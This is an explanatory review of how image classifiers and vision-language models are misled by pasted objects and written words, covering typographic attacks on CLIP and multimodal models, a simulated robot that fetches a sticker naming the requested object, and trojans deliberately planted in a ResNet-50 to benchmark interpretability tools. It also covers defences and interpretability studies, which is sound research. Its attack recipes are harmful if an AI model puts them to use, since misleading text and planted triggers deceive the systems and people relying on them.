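None of these tests is conclusive alone. Counting how often two things appear together is easy but can miss an indirect link, for instance if both often appear on grass. A wider layer also wouldn't help with things that look alike, because the network may have no separate features for them. The cause of the error matters more for repairing the finished network than for adding training pictures, since photographs of whales with baseballs should reduce the error whatever its cause.

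### Editing a shared detector

In *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules* (2021), Santurkar and colleagues aim to change how a network handles a particular concept without collecting a new training set. Their example is a classifier that fails on cars with wooden wheels. Training it further on such cars might not help with wooden-wheeled scooters or trucks. They instead make the network treat any wooden wheel as it treats an ordinary one, so that the correction applies to every kind of vehicle.

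A copy/paste error calls for the opposite edit, which makes the network stop treating two things alike. This edit can cause a new error, as the layer with two units shows. To stop books from counting as fire engines, one could change the fire engine weights from (0.6, 0.8) to (0, 0.8). The picture of palm trees with a bookcase then gives a reading of 4 for fire engines and 5 for palm trees, which fixes the error. But a real fire engine at strength 5 produces the activations 3 and 4, so its fire engine reading falls from 5 to 3.2. Its palm tree reading is still 4, so the network now misclassifies it as palm trees. Deleting unit 1 would have the same effect and would also stop the network from detecting books.

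In a layer with hundreds of units, one edit would do less damage, but it would still affect every feature that overlaps with the edited one. A test of such a repair should therefore include ordinary photographs of the class whose detector changed. Casper and colleagues suggested using copy/paste errors to test editing tools, and their search provides the images for such tests.

### Separating features with sparse autoencoders

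A sparse autoencoder tries to undo the overlap before anyone edits anything. It is a second network, trained on the activations of the first, that rewrites them as a sum of a few features chosen from a long list:

activations ≈ f(1) × n(1) + f(2) × n(2) + … + constant

The n's are directions and the f's are strengths, most of which are zero for any one picture. Training keeps the sum close to the original activations and either penalises large total strength or allows only a fixed number of features at a time. In the two-unit example, the activations (3, 4) could mean books at 3 and palm trees at 4, with a total strength of 7, or fire engines at 5. An ideal autoencoder would output fire engines, which is correct for a picture of a fire engine.

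For the pasted picture, though, it would make the same mistake as the network. The activations (5, 5) can be described exactly as books at 5 and palm trees at 5, a total of 10, or as fire engines at 6.25 and books at 1.25, a total of 7.5. The penalty favours the smaller total, and so the description that includes a fire engine. Larger layers with small overlaps make such mistakes less likely, but pasting creates the kind of unusual combination that is most likely to cause them.

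Researchers have applied sparse autoencoders to many vision models. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) applies them to the self-supervised encoder DINOv2, the image generator Stable Diffusion and the multimodal model LLaVA, and reports interpretable features and competitive results on unfamiliar kinds of images. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) introduces a score, informed by human judgement, that measures how far a feature responds to only one concept. Neither paper shows whether the separated features can be used to remove a particular error.

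Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) come closer to testing that in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*. They trained autoencoders that turned the 768 activations at each position in a CLIP model into 49,152 features. They then found the features that were more active when a spurious cue was present, set them to zero and remeasured accuracy. On Waterbirds, the cue was again the background. On CelebA, the task was now to tell men from women, and the cue was blond hair. As a control, they switched off CLIP's own units in the same way.

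| | CelebA: overall / worst group | Waterbirds: overall / worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged CLIP | 92.8% / 77.8% | 68.8% / 22.4% |
| CLIP's own units switched off | 92.8% / 78.9% | 68.8% / 22.4% |
| Separated features switched off | 93.6% / 81.1% | 72.0% / 24.6% |

The table gives results for the best of twelve layers, which probably overstates the method's performance slightly. Separated features did better than whole units, as expected if the units mix several kinds of content, and they didn't reduce overall accuracy. But the gain on Waterbirds was only about two percentage points. When the researchers allowed accuracy on the other groups to fall by up to 4%, accuracy on the worst group rose to 86.7% on CelebA and 36.6% on Waterbirds, though the Waterbirds figure is still worse than guessing between two classes.

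A separated feature may still be polysemantic. Joseph and colleagues measured how precisely each feature could steer CLIP's output towards particular words, and 10% to 15% of features in the deeper layers passed their threshold. Because the measure counts only how many words a feature promotes, a feature that promotes unrelated words, such as "carrot" and "organization", can score well.

Both tasks involve spurious features learned from the data, so they are weak evidence about baseballs and sharks. Interference might be recognisable from how many features become active, and which ones. Using sparse autoencoders to count active features in a ResNet-18, Gorton and Lewis found that a strong norm-bounded attack raised the average number in the last stage from 126 to 351. A pasted picture that works through one shared detector should add far fewer, mostly features of the pasted object. If the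 target's features also became active, with nothing in the picture to justify them, that would suggest interference.

An autoencoder may not find separate features for things that look alike. If a ResNet-18 has only one feature for black and white patches, the autoencoder will list it as a single feature, and switching it off would remove evidence for killer whales along with the error. One could measure this loss by suppressing the feature that black and white birds activate most and counting how many real killer whales the network still recognises.

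## Written words and symbols as pasted features

Most of the shared detectors described so far respond to things that look alike, such as a baseball's stitching and a shark's mouth. CLIP also has units that respond to things with related meanings, even if they look different. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) describes a Spider-Man unit that responds to spiders, to the costumed hero and to the written word "spider". If a word activates the same unit as the thing it names, writing the word on a photograph should have much the same effect as pasting in a picture of the thing.

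A typographic attack adds written words or symbols to a scene so that a model reports what is written instead of what is shown. The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans* describes two examples. CLIP labelled an apple "iPod" when the picture included a handwritten note with that word, and it labelled a poodle "piggy bank" when the picture contained several dollar signs.

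### Dollar signs and piggy banks

Pasting dollar signs onto a photo of a poodle makes CLIP RN50x4, whose image encoder is an enlarged ResNet-50, classify it as a piggy bank. OpenAI traces this error to a single "finance" unit, number 1330, which responds to both piggy banks and the characters "$$$", so adding dollar signs raises the score for "piggy bank".

Goh and colleagues measured how often such attacks work. They trained a linear ImageNet classifier on top of CLIP's image encoder, and it labelled 74.2% of unaltered photographs correctly. They wrote each text at the same eight positions on 1,000 validation photographs. They counted an attack as successful if it changed the top label to the target.

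| Text | Target class | Pixels changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| "trash" | waste container | 7.6% | 95.4% |
| "shark" | great white shark | 8.3% | 62.2% |
| "meow" | Siamese cat | 8.4% | 46.5% |
| "$$$" | piggy bank | 7.0% | 36.4% |

The best attacks reached 97%. Adding the word "pizza" to one photograph lowered the confidence in "Chihuahua" from 17.5% to 1.5% and raised the confidence in "pizza" from at most 1.9% to 83.7%. The softmax formula implies that the difference between the two logits changed by at least 6.

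The 1,000 photographs came from at least 20 classes, at 50 per class, so even the dollar signs worked on more than a third of a varied set of pictures. The natural patches found with SNAFUE for getting clothing classified as traffic objects did much worse, and only one in 1,000 reached a success rate of 50%. The two studies used different networks, and eight copies of a text may have more effect than one patch, but the difference is very large.

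Goh and colleagues found "trash", "meow" and "$$$" by looking for units that respond to particular kinds of text. They found "shark" and "pizza" by trying the names of ImageNet classes. The first method resembles the one that led Mu and Andreas to the igloo, except that the attacker can write the content down instead of looking for a picture of it.

Learning to read also seems to make the network use one detector for some unrelated things. One unit responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, which have little in common except their first letters. Goh and colleagues call such units "conjoined" and suggest that they may be left over from early in training, when the network could not yet tell the words apart. The researchers haven't ruled out coincidence.

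### Why captions make words strong evidence

CLIP's training rewards the use of anything in a picture that helps to pick out its caption from the other 32,767 in the batch. Captions often repeat words visible in the picture, such as the name on a shop sign or the title on a book cover. Suppose that a word written in a picture appears in that picture's caption 20% of the time, but in only 0.1% of other captions. Finding the word in a caption then multiplies the odds of a match by 200, which raises the logit by ln 200 ≈ 5.3. At a temperature of 0.01, this is a rise of 0.053 in cosine similarity, more than the 0.03 that separated the two labels in the earlier example with a grey whale and a great white shark.

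Training on ImageNet does less to teach a network to read, since the label usually doesn't depend on writing in the photograph. The network can still learn to use printed words if they predict the class. A ResNet-18 did this without any captions when Hernandez and colleagues trained it on pictures with class names in the corner.

*SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence that the training pictures matter. Its dataset contains 1,162 photographs, each showing an object next to a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word. A CLIP-type model has to choose between the name of the object and the word on the note. The paper compares vision transformers of the same design that one team had trained on different selections from CommonPool, a pool of web pictures.

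| Training pictures | Accuracy with the word covered | Accuracy with the word visible |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 98.0% | 88.7% |
| Captions that overlap with ImageNet class names | 98.4% | 91.8% |
| Pictures and captions that OpenAI's CLIP rated as similar | 98.5% | 71.2% |

The last filter made the model much more vulnerable, although accuracy on images without the words hardly changed. A likely reason is that OpenAI's CLIP recognizes text in images. It gives a high rating to a picture that contains the words of its own caption, so the filter keeps many such pictures, and training on them further encourages a model to use written words.

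### An error or a misread task?

The note on the apple meets several conditions for a copy/paste attack. It is an ordinary object, nobody has optimized its pixels, and the apple stays visible. It also doesn't show an iPod, though it names one. Pictures of African elephants didn't count as an attack aimed at "Indian elephant" because they were fair evidence for the target, and a name could be considered fair evidence too. Real-world labels are usually true, like "flour" on a jar, and a person who couldn't see into a white box marked "iPod" would also go by the label.

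One could even argue that the error comes only from an ambiguous task. CLIP chooses the sentence that best fits a picture, but the task doesn't specify whether to match the object or the writing. A reasonable caption for the apple might well mention the word "iPod".

This can't explain Goh and colleagues' success rates, because they trained their classifier's last layer on ImageNet photographs labeled by object, without any written instruction. The instruction also seems clear enough for other models. When Westerhoff and colleagues asked GPT-4o which of two things a picture depicted, it chose the object in 96.8% of the SCAM photographs. By the rule that a label is an error if a person would not accept it, "iPod" is an error when the question is what object the picture shows.

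How surprising the error is depends on the text. "Shark" is part of the target's name, and "trash" is nearly a synonym for the contents of a waste container, whereas "meow" and "$$$" are only associated with their targets. A person wouldn't mistake a poodle for a piggy bank because of dollar signs, so the dollar-sign attack fits the definition of a copy/paste attack much better than the iPod note. It also succeeded less often than the attacks with "trash" and "shark". The target's name is the better choice for an attacker who only wants to change the label, but a symbol merely associated with the target reveals more about the network.

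Misleading words affect people too. In the Stroop effect, people take longer and make more mistakes when naming the colour of a word that spells a different colour. Goh and colleagues gave CLIP the same kind of task and found a very high error rate. They point out that CLIP can't spend more time on a harder picture.

Lu, Yin and Huang (2026), in *QuISE*, separate the effect of a word's meaning from that of its appearance, which is hard to do with a pasted object. They asked two multimodal models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-OneVision-8B, questions about 600 pictures with misleading text. The models' average accuracy was 88.9% without the text and 57.1% with it. Blurring, rotating or shrinking the words, lowering their contrast or changing their font raised accuracy only to 64.6%, while removing the words, making them meaningless or replacing them with neutral ones raised it to 86.6%. The errors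 therefore depended mostly on what the words meant. The equivalent test for a pasted baseball would be to change everything about the ball except its stitching, and then to change only the stitching.

### Sticky notes and newer models

Nine people took the SCAM photographs with their own phones, covering 660 objects and 206 words. Each photograph includes a note with a word on it, and has a second version in which the word is painted over but the note remains. The note hides the same part of the scene in both versions, so this can't explain why accuracy is lower when the word is visible.

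Across 99 CLIP-type models, the handwritten words lowered accuracy by 26 percentage points on average. Words added digitally to the same notes lowered it by 36 points. Both figures come from tests in which the models chose between two labels, one of which was the word on the note. If the list of classes didn't include the word, an attack would have to work by association, as the dollar signs do.

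The models also varied widely around this average. One of OpenAI's original models fell from 99.2% without the words to 33.9% with them, well below the 50% it would get by guessing, because it chose the word over the object in about two thirds of the pictures. A small model trained on fewer CommonPool pictures scored 88.1% without the words and 89.8% with them, probably because it had never learned to read. A high score on typographic attacks is therefore an achievement only if the model can read the words and still names the object.

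Westerhoff and colleagues also tested multimodal language models, with a multiple-choice question about what the picture depicts.

| Model | Word covered | Word visible |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.6, 7 billion parameters | 97.5% | 58.4% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 34 billion parameters | 99.0% | 84.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 99.4% | 84.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% |

Both LLaVA models use the same image encoder, which scored 33.9% on its own. The larger language model apparently makes better use of the encoder's output. Size alone doesn't determine accuracy, since Llama 3.2, with 90 billion parameters, reached only 71.0%. Adding a warning about typographic attacks to the question made little difference.

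SCAM has become too easy for some newer models. Lu and colleagues report that GPT-4.1 mini answered 99.1% of SCAM's handwritten examples correctly. It scored 86.8% on SceneTAP, whose misleading text is planned to fit naturally into the scene, and 54.8% on "self-generated" attacks, in which a multimodal model chooses misleading text to suit the picture. InternVL3.5-8B scored just 4.5% on the self-generated attacks. A random word on a sticky note is evidently a weaker attack than a plausible wrong answer.

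The logos and other web graphics that Qraitem and colleagues collected can also strengthen an attack, and the wordless ones are more like the dollar signs than the iPod note. As a defence, Qraitem and colleagues proposed having the model look for suspicious text or logos before it answers. When Lu and colleagues tried this against misleading text, it raised the overall accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL from 46.8% to 52.0% but lowered that of GPT-4.1 mini from 72.7% to 71.9%.

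In *Sorry Robot, Happy Human*, İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues (2026) tested the most recent models with published results on misleading text. They made 300 pictures, each with two overlapping phrases, one drawn in thin, sharp outlines and the other in soft shading. Ten people read the shaded phrases correctly 96.3% of the time. Six models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, read 1% or less of them correctly, even when told how the two phrases were arranged. The models read most of the outlined phrases correctly.

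When the researchers shrank the pictures to 64 by 64 pixels, the outlines disappeared and the models read 93.7% to 100% of the shaded phrases. So the models can read soft shading, but sharp outlines in the same place override it. The test measured reading, so it doesn't show how often a word changes an object's label. But the result makes typographic attacks harder to predict, because a model may not read the same words a person does. Nobody seems to have published tests of typographic attacks on GPT-6, Gemini 4 or Claude Fable yet.

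### A robot that fetches the label

Iranmanesh and Liu (2026), in *Not What You Asked For*, studied what happens when a machine acts on such an error. They used a simulated household robot that has to find an object, pick it up and carry it elsewhere. The robot's own object detector doesn't respond to writing, so they added CLIP to make the final choice of object. CLIP compared a cut-out image of each detected object with the request, and the best match counted as the goal if its similarity was above 0.28.

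They then placed a sticker in the room with the requested object's name on it. The robot picked up the wrong thing in 40 of 59 trials, or 67.8%. In 37 of those 40, it took the sticker itself. In the other three, the sticker was partly hidden behind a knife, and the robot took the knife.

The requested objects had similarities of 0.28 to 0.30 and other objects had 0.17 to 0.25. The stickers scored in the same range as the requested objects, so a stricter threshold would not have helped. The robot also stored its labels in a map of the room, so in several trials it came back for a sticker that was no longer in view.

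The success rate applies to conditions that favoured the attacker. The sticker was easy to see and closer to the robot's starting point than the real object. The 59 trials were the only ones out of 1,199 in which the robot had found the right object and carried it to its destination when there was no sticker. The study shows what can go wrong if a robot relies on CLIP in this way, but the original robot would not have made the mistake. The error also can't be excused as a misreading of the task, since someone who asks for a cup doesn't want a sticker that says "cup".

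### Separating written words from objects

*Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP* (Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau, 2022) investigated whether CLIP stores written words separately from what pictures show. If it did, one could remove the words and keep the rest. According to *Zero-Shot Visual Concept Blending Without Text Guidance* (2025), the 2022 paper showed that a linear projection of CLIP's embeddings can separate the two.

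In the simplest case, a projection removes one direction w, of length 1, from an embedding e:

e′ = e − (e · w) × w

If w carries the written word, e′ no longer contains it. Removing w also weakens any visual feature whose direction overlaps with it. A feature with an overlap of 0.3 keeps 1 − 0.3² = 91% of its strength, but one with an overlap of 0.9 keeps only 19%. Some overlaps are probably large, because the finance unit responds to both the symbol and the object.

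In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) intervened earlier, at the point where the words enter CLIP's summary of the picture. They worked with vision transformers, which collect this summary in the class token. They trained separate linear classifiers to predict the object and the written word from the class token after each layer. Information about the object built up gradually across the layers, while information about the word appeared abruptly in the second half of the network. By the last layer, the word classifier was correct more than 99% of the time.

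To find the attention heads responsible, they added text to the bottom of 10,000 photographs and calculated for each head:

text share = (class token's attention to patches with text) / (class token's attention to all patches)

A few heads, all in the second half, had a much higher share than the rest. Hufe and colleagues tested the heads in order, starting with the highest share, and switched off each one whose removal improved accuracy on pictures with misleading words. They stopped before accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by a full percentage point. In the smallest model, they switched off 8 of 144 heads. For a picture of a firearm with the word "banana" on it, confidence in "firearm" rose from 3.2% to 75.4%.

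Without these heads, five CLIP models were 17 to 22 percentage points more accurate on ImageNet-100 pictures with misleading words. Their accuracy on the ordinary versions of these pictures fell by at most 0.7 points. On a test of word recognition, however, accuracy dropped by 8 to 30 points, with the largest drop from 65.8% to 35.5%. The heads evidently help the models read, so a model without them is a poor choice for any task that involves signs or documents.

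The loss may be acceptable for a medical classifier. Hufe and colleagues found that misleading words lowered the accuracy of a CLIP-based model for skin lesions from 84.1% to 62.1% on one set of pictures. Switching off the text-reading heads brought accuracy back up to 81.4%.

Hufe and colleagues also tested a much simpler defence, which runs a text detector on every picture and blurs whatever it finds. On ImageNet-100, it gave higher accuracy than Dyslexify in all five models and changed ordinary accuracy by less than 0.3 points. But the detector has to run on every new picture, while Dyslexify switches off the heads only once. Switching off the heads also tests a claim about which parts of the network cause the error, while blurring gives no information about how CLIP reads.

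### Finding the text-reading heads without labels

A head can attend to a patch without passing on much information from it. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, therefore take into account what the head passes on as well as where it gets it. For a direction u in the head's output, they calculate

F = A(1) × V(1) + A(2) × V(2) + … + A(N) × V(N)

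attribution(j) = A(j) × (V(j) − F)

Here A(j) is the attention to patch j, V(j) is the component of that patch's contribution along u, and F is the head's total output along u. The attribution is the rate at which F would rise if the head shifted slightly more attention to patch j.

For example, a picture might have three patches that show a word, a cat's ear and some grass, with attention of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and values along u of 4, 3 and 0. F is then 2.9, and the attributions are 0.55, 0.03 and −0.58. Liu and colleagues set negative attributions to zero and compare the average for patches with text, 0.55, with the average for the others, 0.015. The text accounts for 0.55 / 0.565 = 97% of the sum of these averages, so along this direction the head mostly passes on information from the patch with the word.

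The method tries many random directions for each head and averages the results, so nobody has to know in advance which directions stand for words. It then switches off the heads that score well above the others in their layer. The search uses 1,280 pictures with added text, needs no class labels, and takes less than a minute.

The table compares average accuracy over five CLIP models. Defense-Prefix, an earlier method, learns an extra word to put in front of each class name and leaves the image encoder unchanged. The accuracy figure for unmodified models on ordinary pictures comes from Hufe and colleagues.

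| Method | RTA-100, handwritten notes | Materzyńska and colleagues' handwritten notes | Words edited into ImageNet-100 | Ordinary ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.1% | 51.3% | 57.7% | 81.2% |
| Defense-Prefix | 63.6% | 67.8% | 70.1% | 81.4% |
| Dyslexify | 67.0% | 67.6% | 72.8% | 81.3% |
| Concept localization | 71.7% | 78.7% | 77.0% | 81.0% |

Concept localization gave the largest gains and lowered ordinary accuracy by about 0.2 points. The comparison slightly disadvantages Dyslexify because its heads were selected using the same small sample of pictures. With its full training set, Dyslexify averaged 68.5% and 70.7% on the two sets of handwritten notes, still lower than concept localization.

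The gains almost vanish in multimodal language models. Liu and colleagues applied their method to the image encoders of seven models from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and Gemma 3 families, and accuracy on questions about attacked pictures rose by only 0.01 to 1.73 points. One possible reason is that these models pass information from every patch to the language model. A pasted word may then influence the answer through routes that matter little in CLIP, where everything has to go through the class token.

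Lu and colleagues propose a defence that works from outside the model, so it can also protect models whose weights are secret. It replaces any text that might influence the answer with words unrelated to the question or the picture. It does this twice, with different words, and accepts the new answer only if both versions produce it. Otherwise it keeps the original answer. Overall accuracy under attack rose from 72.7% to 85.8% for GPT-4.1 mini and from 46.8% to 78.0% for Qwen2.5-VL. Qwen2.5-VL lost no accuracy on ordinary pictures of aircraft, food and ImageNet objects, but it kept only about 80% of its original score on questions that require reading.

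## Does a successful attack show that the explanation is right?

Hufe and colleagues tested their explanation directly by switching off CLIP's text-reading heads, the part of the network it was about. Most explanations of copy/paste errors have less direct evidence. Someone forms an idea of what a network responds to, predicts that a certain object will cause an error, pastes it in and sees the error occur. Casper and colleagues wrote in 2021 that it is easy to develop an interpretation of a network and harder to show that it leads to a useful understanding. They count a successful copy/paste attack as evidence of such understanding, because a person has to understand the mistake well enough to cause it.

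Written out in steps, the argument is:

1. Someone proposes that a feature F moves a network's answer from class S towards class T.
2. If that is right, pasting natural images that have F into pictures of S should have this effect.
3. A natural image contains no optimized hidden pattern that could cause the error instead.
4. The pastes do cause the error, and more often than fair control pastes.
5. So the explanation captures something the network uses.

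In the bee attack, F is colourful balls, S is "bee", T is "fly" and the natural image is a traffic light. How much one success supports the explanation depends on how likely the success would have been anyway:

odds after = odds before × P(success if the explanation is right) / P(success if it is wrong)

If an attack has a 0.6 probability of succeeding when the explanation is right and 0.1 when it is wrong, a success multiplies the odds that the explanation is right by 6. If an experimenter keeps trying pastes until one works, both probabilities approach 1 and the success is almost no evidence. Most objections to treating a success as evidence are reasons to think that an attack is more likely than it seems to succeed even when the explanation is wrong.

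### What else the paste could be doing

A pasted image may cause an error only because it hides the subject. Carter and colleagues used noise patches to address this objection, and comparing logits is a finer check. If the classifier uses a baseball's stitching as evidence for a shark, the logit for "great white shark" should be higher with the baseball than with a neutral patch of the same size in the same place. In the toy model of the whale, the shark logit is 6.1 when a baseball covers 30% of the picture and 4.9 when a neutral patch does, so the ball itself adds 1.2.

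It is harder to show that the named feature is the cause. Pasting in a photograph of a traffic light adds coloured circles, but also a dark upright box, the hard edges of the pasted square, and perhaps a pole and some sky. In the attack from "redbone" to "vizsla", Casper and colleagues saw five things recur in the successful pictures, including brown animals and green grass. Any one or combination of these could be the cause, which gives 2⁵ − 1 = 31 possible explanations, and the attack's success alone doesn't show which is right.

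The usual reply is to use many photographs that share F, which works if their other properties vary. SNAFUE's ten best pictures for a pair of classes are a poor sample because the search selects pictures whose embeddings resemble those of the same few synthetic patches. If the patches contain both brown fur and green grass, many of the pictures will too, and ten successes are then much weaker evidence than ten independent tests would be.

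The claim about hidden patterns has a similar gap. Casper and colleagues ask whether their synthetic patches work because of "their interpretable qualities" or because of "hidden motifs". Using a natural photograph rules out motifs added by an optimizer, but not the invisible but useful patterns that Ilyas and colleagues found in ordinary photographs. One way to test this is to paste in a simple drawing of a traffic light, or a toy one. These have the coloured circles but few of the fine patterns of a photograph, so if they also work, the circles are the more likely cause.

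### Selection and unreported failures

For most of the attacks in the 2021 study, the researchers tried up to ten natural patches. If an unrelated picture had a 5% chance of working, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one of ten worked (1 − 0.95¹⁰). The researchers did not apply this limit to the attack from "traffic light" to "fly", but Casper and colleagues later reported that it still failed. There may be many other failed predictions that nobody published. If an interpretability tool suggests 20 attacks and four of them work, a paper that shows only those four makes the tool look reliable, even though its success rate is 20%.

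Selection doesn't make the errors less real. If a ResNet-50 classifies a bee with a traffic light as a fly, it makes that mistake however many other objects the researchers tried first. An engineer who wants a list of faults can ignore much of this objection. The objection matters to someone who infers from the attack that "colourful balls" is the right description, or that the method that suggested it is good. Selection alone also can't explain the success rates of SNAFUE's best patches.

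### A stronger design

In a better experiment, researchers would make their prediction before pasting anything. For example, they might predict that red stitching on a white shoe will push the label towards "great white shark" but a plain white ball will not. This is a good prediction because it includes a case that should fail. Vaguer explanations, such as "black and white patches", also need predictions made in advance, because almost any successful attack using a picture of a bird, a newspaper or a chessboard would seem to confirm them.

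The pasted images would then come in matched sets that differ in one property. To test the effect of the stitching, an experimenter could take images of a baseball and a white shoe with red stitches, and edit a copy of each to remove the stitches. The experimenter would paste all four into the same photographs at the same positions, and measure the logit for "shark" minus the logit for "whale". The figures below are invented, and show the average change in this difference compared with pasting a plain grey square.

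| | Red stitching | Stitching removed |
|---|---|---|
| Ball | +2.4 | +0.5 |
| Shoe | +2.1 | +0.2 |

Stitching adds 1.9 points on both objects, while being a ball adds only 0.3, so the explanation would pass the test. If the stitched shoe had scored 0.3, the explanation would be wrong, because the network would be responding to baseballs as a whole. The original attack would have succeeded just as well in that case.

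Such a test needs few photographs because each one serves as its own control. If the difference between two matched pastes has a standard deviation of 1.5 from photograph to photograph, the average over 50 photographs has a standard error of 1.5 / √50 = 0.21, so an effect of half a point would be more than two standard errors from zero. The experimenter should choose the pastes on one set of photographs, measure them on another, and report every result, including the pastes that had no effect.

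Even a design this good tests only what the network responds to. Mu and Andreas chose the igloo because of one particular unit, and the attack could have succeeded through other units. For the last layer, the unit's share of the effect is easy to calculate:

share(k) = change in a(k) × (w(T,k) − w(S,k)) / total change in (logit(T) − logit(S))

Suppose the igloo raises the unit's mean activation by 3, the unit's weight to "clean room" is 0.5 higher than its weight to "corridor", and the gap between the two logits changes by 2.5. The unit then accounts for 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 of that change, or 60%. If its share were only 5%, the prediction would have come true for reasons largely unrelated to the formula behind it.

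### When no attack turns up

A failed prediction is evidence against an explanation, but getting from "F moves S towards T" to "this paste will change the label" also requires assuming that the paste is large enough, that the network detects F in it, and that nothing else in the picture pushes the network towards a different label. For example, a large baseball produces the label "baseball", but that doesn't show that stitching is irrelevant to "shark". Measuring the logits helps here too, since they can move in the predicted direction without changing the label.

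If a particular paste fails on all 50 photographs in a random sample, we can be 95% confident that its true success rate is below 6%. A search that finds no effective paste is much weaker evidence that none exists, because it may have missed one. In one experiment, Casper and colleagues trained the network to respond to four pictures, then added those pictures to SNAFUE's candidates. Each picture caused its target label in 92% to 98% of tests, but SNAFUE returned the right picture among its ten best in only two of the four cases. Its filter for pictures of the target class may have removed the other two.

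If a search finds an existing fault half the time and never reports a false one, an unsuccessful search lowers a 50% probability of a fault to 33%. Four cases are also too few to establish the detection rate, which could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 93%. So when SNAFUE finds no attack between two classes, an engineer has little reason to conclude that the network separates them safely.

### Planting faults to get a known answer

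The four pictures were triggers for trojans, which are faults that researchers plant in a network. The people who plant a trojan know the correct explanation in advance, which nobody does for a natural fault, so they can check whether a tool leads others to it. *What Do You See?* (2020) had already used this idea to test seven explanation methods on 36 ImageNet classifiers with trojans.

In 2023, Casper and colleagues planted 12 trojans in a ResNet-50 by altering a small part of the ImageNet training set and training the network on it for two more passes. They chose the target classes at random. The network's accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by 2.9 percentage points.

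| Type of trojan (four of each) | Example | Pictures altered | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | a smiley emoji pasted into any picture gives "bullfrog" | 1 in 3,000 | 92–98% |
| Style | any picture redrawn in the style of elephant skin gives "ice cream" | 1 in 3,000 | 82–100% |
| Natural feature | a fork anywhere in a photograph gives "cicada" | 1 in 1,500 | 31–43% |

For the natural-feature trojans, the researchers used a detector to find training photographs that already contained a fork, then changed the labels of about 850 of them to "cicada" without editing the pictures. Half of the patch and style trojans worked on only one source class. For example, adding a strawberry to a picture of a red wolf made the network label it "goose". To teach the network this combination, the researchers also added strawberries to pictures of other classes without changing their labels. They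 blurred the edges of the pasted patches so that the network wouldn't learn to respond to sharp edges instead.

They first tested 16 attribution methods, which mark the parts of a picture that influenced the label. They ran each method on pictures containing a patch trigger and scored it by the correlation between its map and the trigger's true position. Many of the methods had trouble beating a simple edge detector, which doesn't use the network at all. Five did slightly better on average, and only occlusion, which covers parts of the picture and records how the output changes, beat it consistently. The measure is somewhat harsh, because a method that marked only the eyes of the smiley would lose points even if the eyes were the part that influenced the label. But the task was easy, because the pictures already contained the trigger.

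The main test used nine tools that had to produce the trigger themselves. Seven came from earlier work: adversarial patches, feature-level adversaries, four versions of feature visualization, and TABOR, which was designed to reconstruct trojan triggers. The other two were SNAFUE and a new version of feature-level adversaries that retrains the image generator so it can produce any number of different patches. For every trojan, each tool except SNAFUE made 100 pictures and kept the ten that best met its own objective. SNAFUE selected photographs instead.

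A thousand people then judged the results, 100 for each of the nine tools and another 100 who saw the output of all nine. For each trojan, they looked at the pictures and picked the trigger from eight options of similar colour or meaning. The table shows the share of correct answers, averaged over the four trojans of each type.

| Tool | Patch | Style | Natural feature | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
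| TABOR | 20% | 27% | 9% | 18% |
| Feature visualization, best version | 62% | 6% | 45% | 37% |
| Adversarial patches | 48% | 18% | 25% | 30% |
| Feature-level adversaries | 51% | 12% | 80% | 47% |
| Feature-level adversaries, retrained generator | 42% | 13% | 71% | 42% |
| SNAFUE | 29% | 10% | 77% | 39% |
| All nine tools together | 58% | 8% | 81% | 49% |
| Guessing | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

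Casper and colleagues emphasize that no tool reached 50% overall. But on natural-feature trojans, the type most like copy/paste attacks, the three tools based on feature-level adversaries led people to the right object 71% to 80% of the time on average. Every tool failed on style trojans, although these changed the label far more reliably than forks or apples did. People's ability to find a fault evidently depends more on whether the tool can depict its trigger than on how often the fault occurs.

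The ranking of the best tools is uncertain. Feature-level adversaries scored 99% on one trojan and 1% on another, so a different dozen trojans could easily have changed the order. Multiple-choice questions can also make a useless picture seem informative. TABOR's pictures for the style trojans were essentially noise, yet people chose the right answer 27% of the time, presumably because the noise happened to look slightly more like the right answer than the alternatives did.

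The benchmark also used CLIP as a cheaper judge on the same tests. CLIP's average confidence in the right answer was between 6% and 21%, depending on the tool, so people were clearly better. The scores for SNAFUE and feature-level adversaries call for some caution because the group that developed the benchmark also developed these tools.

### The 2024 competition

A competition at SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning, opened the benchmark to other researchers. According to MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*, entrants could win $4,000 by beating the 49% record with a new method, and $1,000 for identifying each of four more natural-feature trojans whose triggers the organisers had kept secret. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports that Yun's team set a new record with a modified version of the retrained generator.

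For the secret trojans, entrants knew the target class and had one guess each, with no list of options.

| Entry | "Lawn mower" | "Drum" | "Coho salmon" | "Punching bag" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct trigger | spoon | carrot | chair | potted plant |
| Yun and colleagues | wooden spoon | carrot | chair | flowerpot |
| Nicolson | spoon | carrot | chair | potted plant |
| Moore and colleagues | spoon | basket | chair | potted plant |
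| Tagade and Rumbelow | spoon | carrot | chair | Christmas tree |
| Nguyen, using SNAFUE | spoon | barrel | white dog | boxing gloves |

SNAFUE had one correct guess in four, compared with 77% on natural features in the survey. Four guesses by one entrant is a small sample. Naming a trigger without options is also harder, but an engineer with an unknown fault has to do the same.

Some of the guesses marked wrong may reflect real associations. Boxing gloves are used with punching bags, and a barrel looks like a drum, so the network may well have learned to link them from ordinary photographs. The benchmark has only one right answer per target class and counts any other association as a mistake. A copy/paste test of boxing gloves would have shown whether SNAFUE had found a real weakness.

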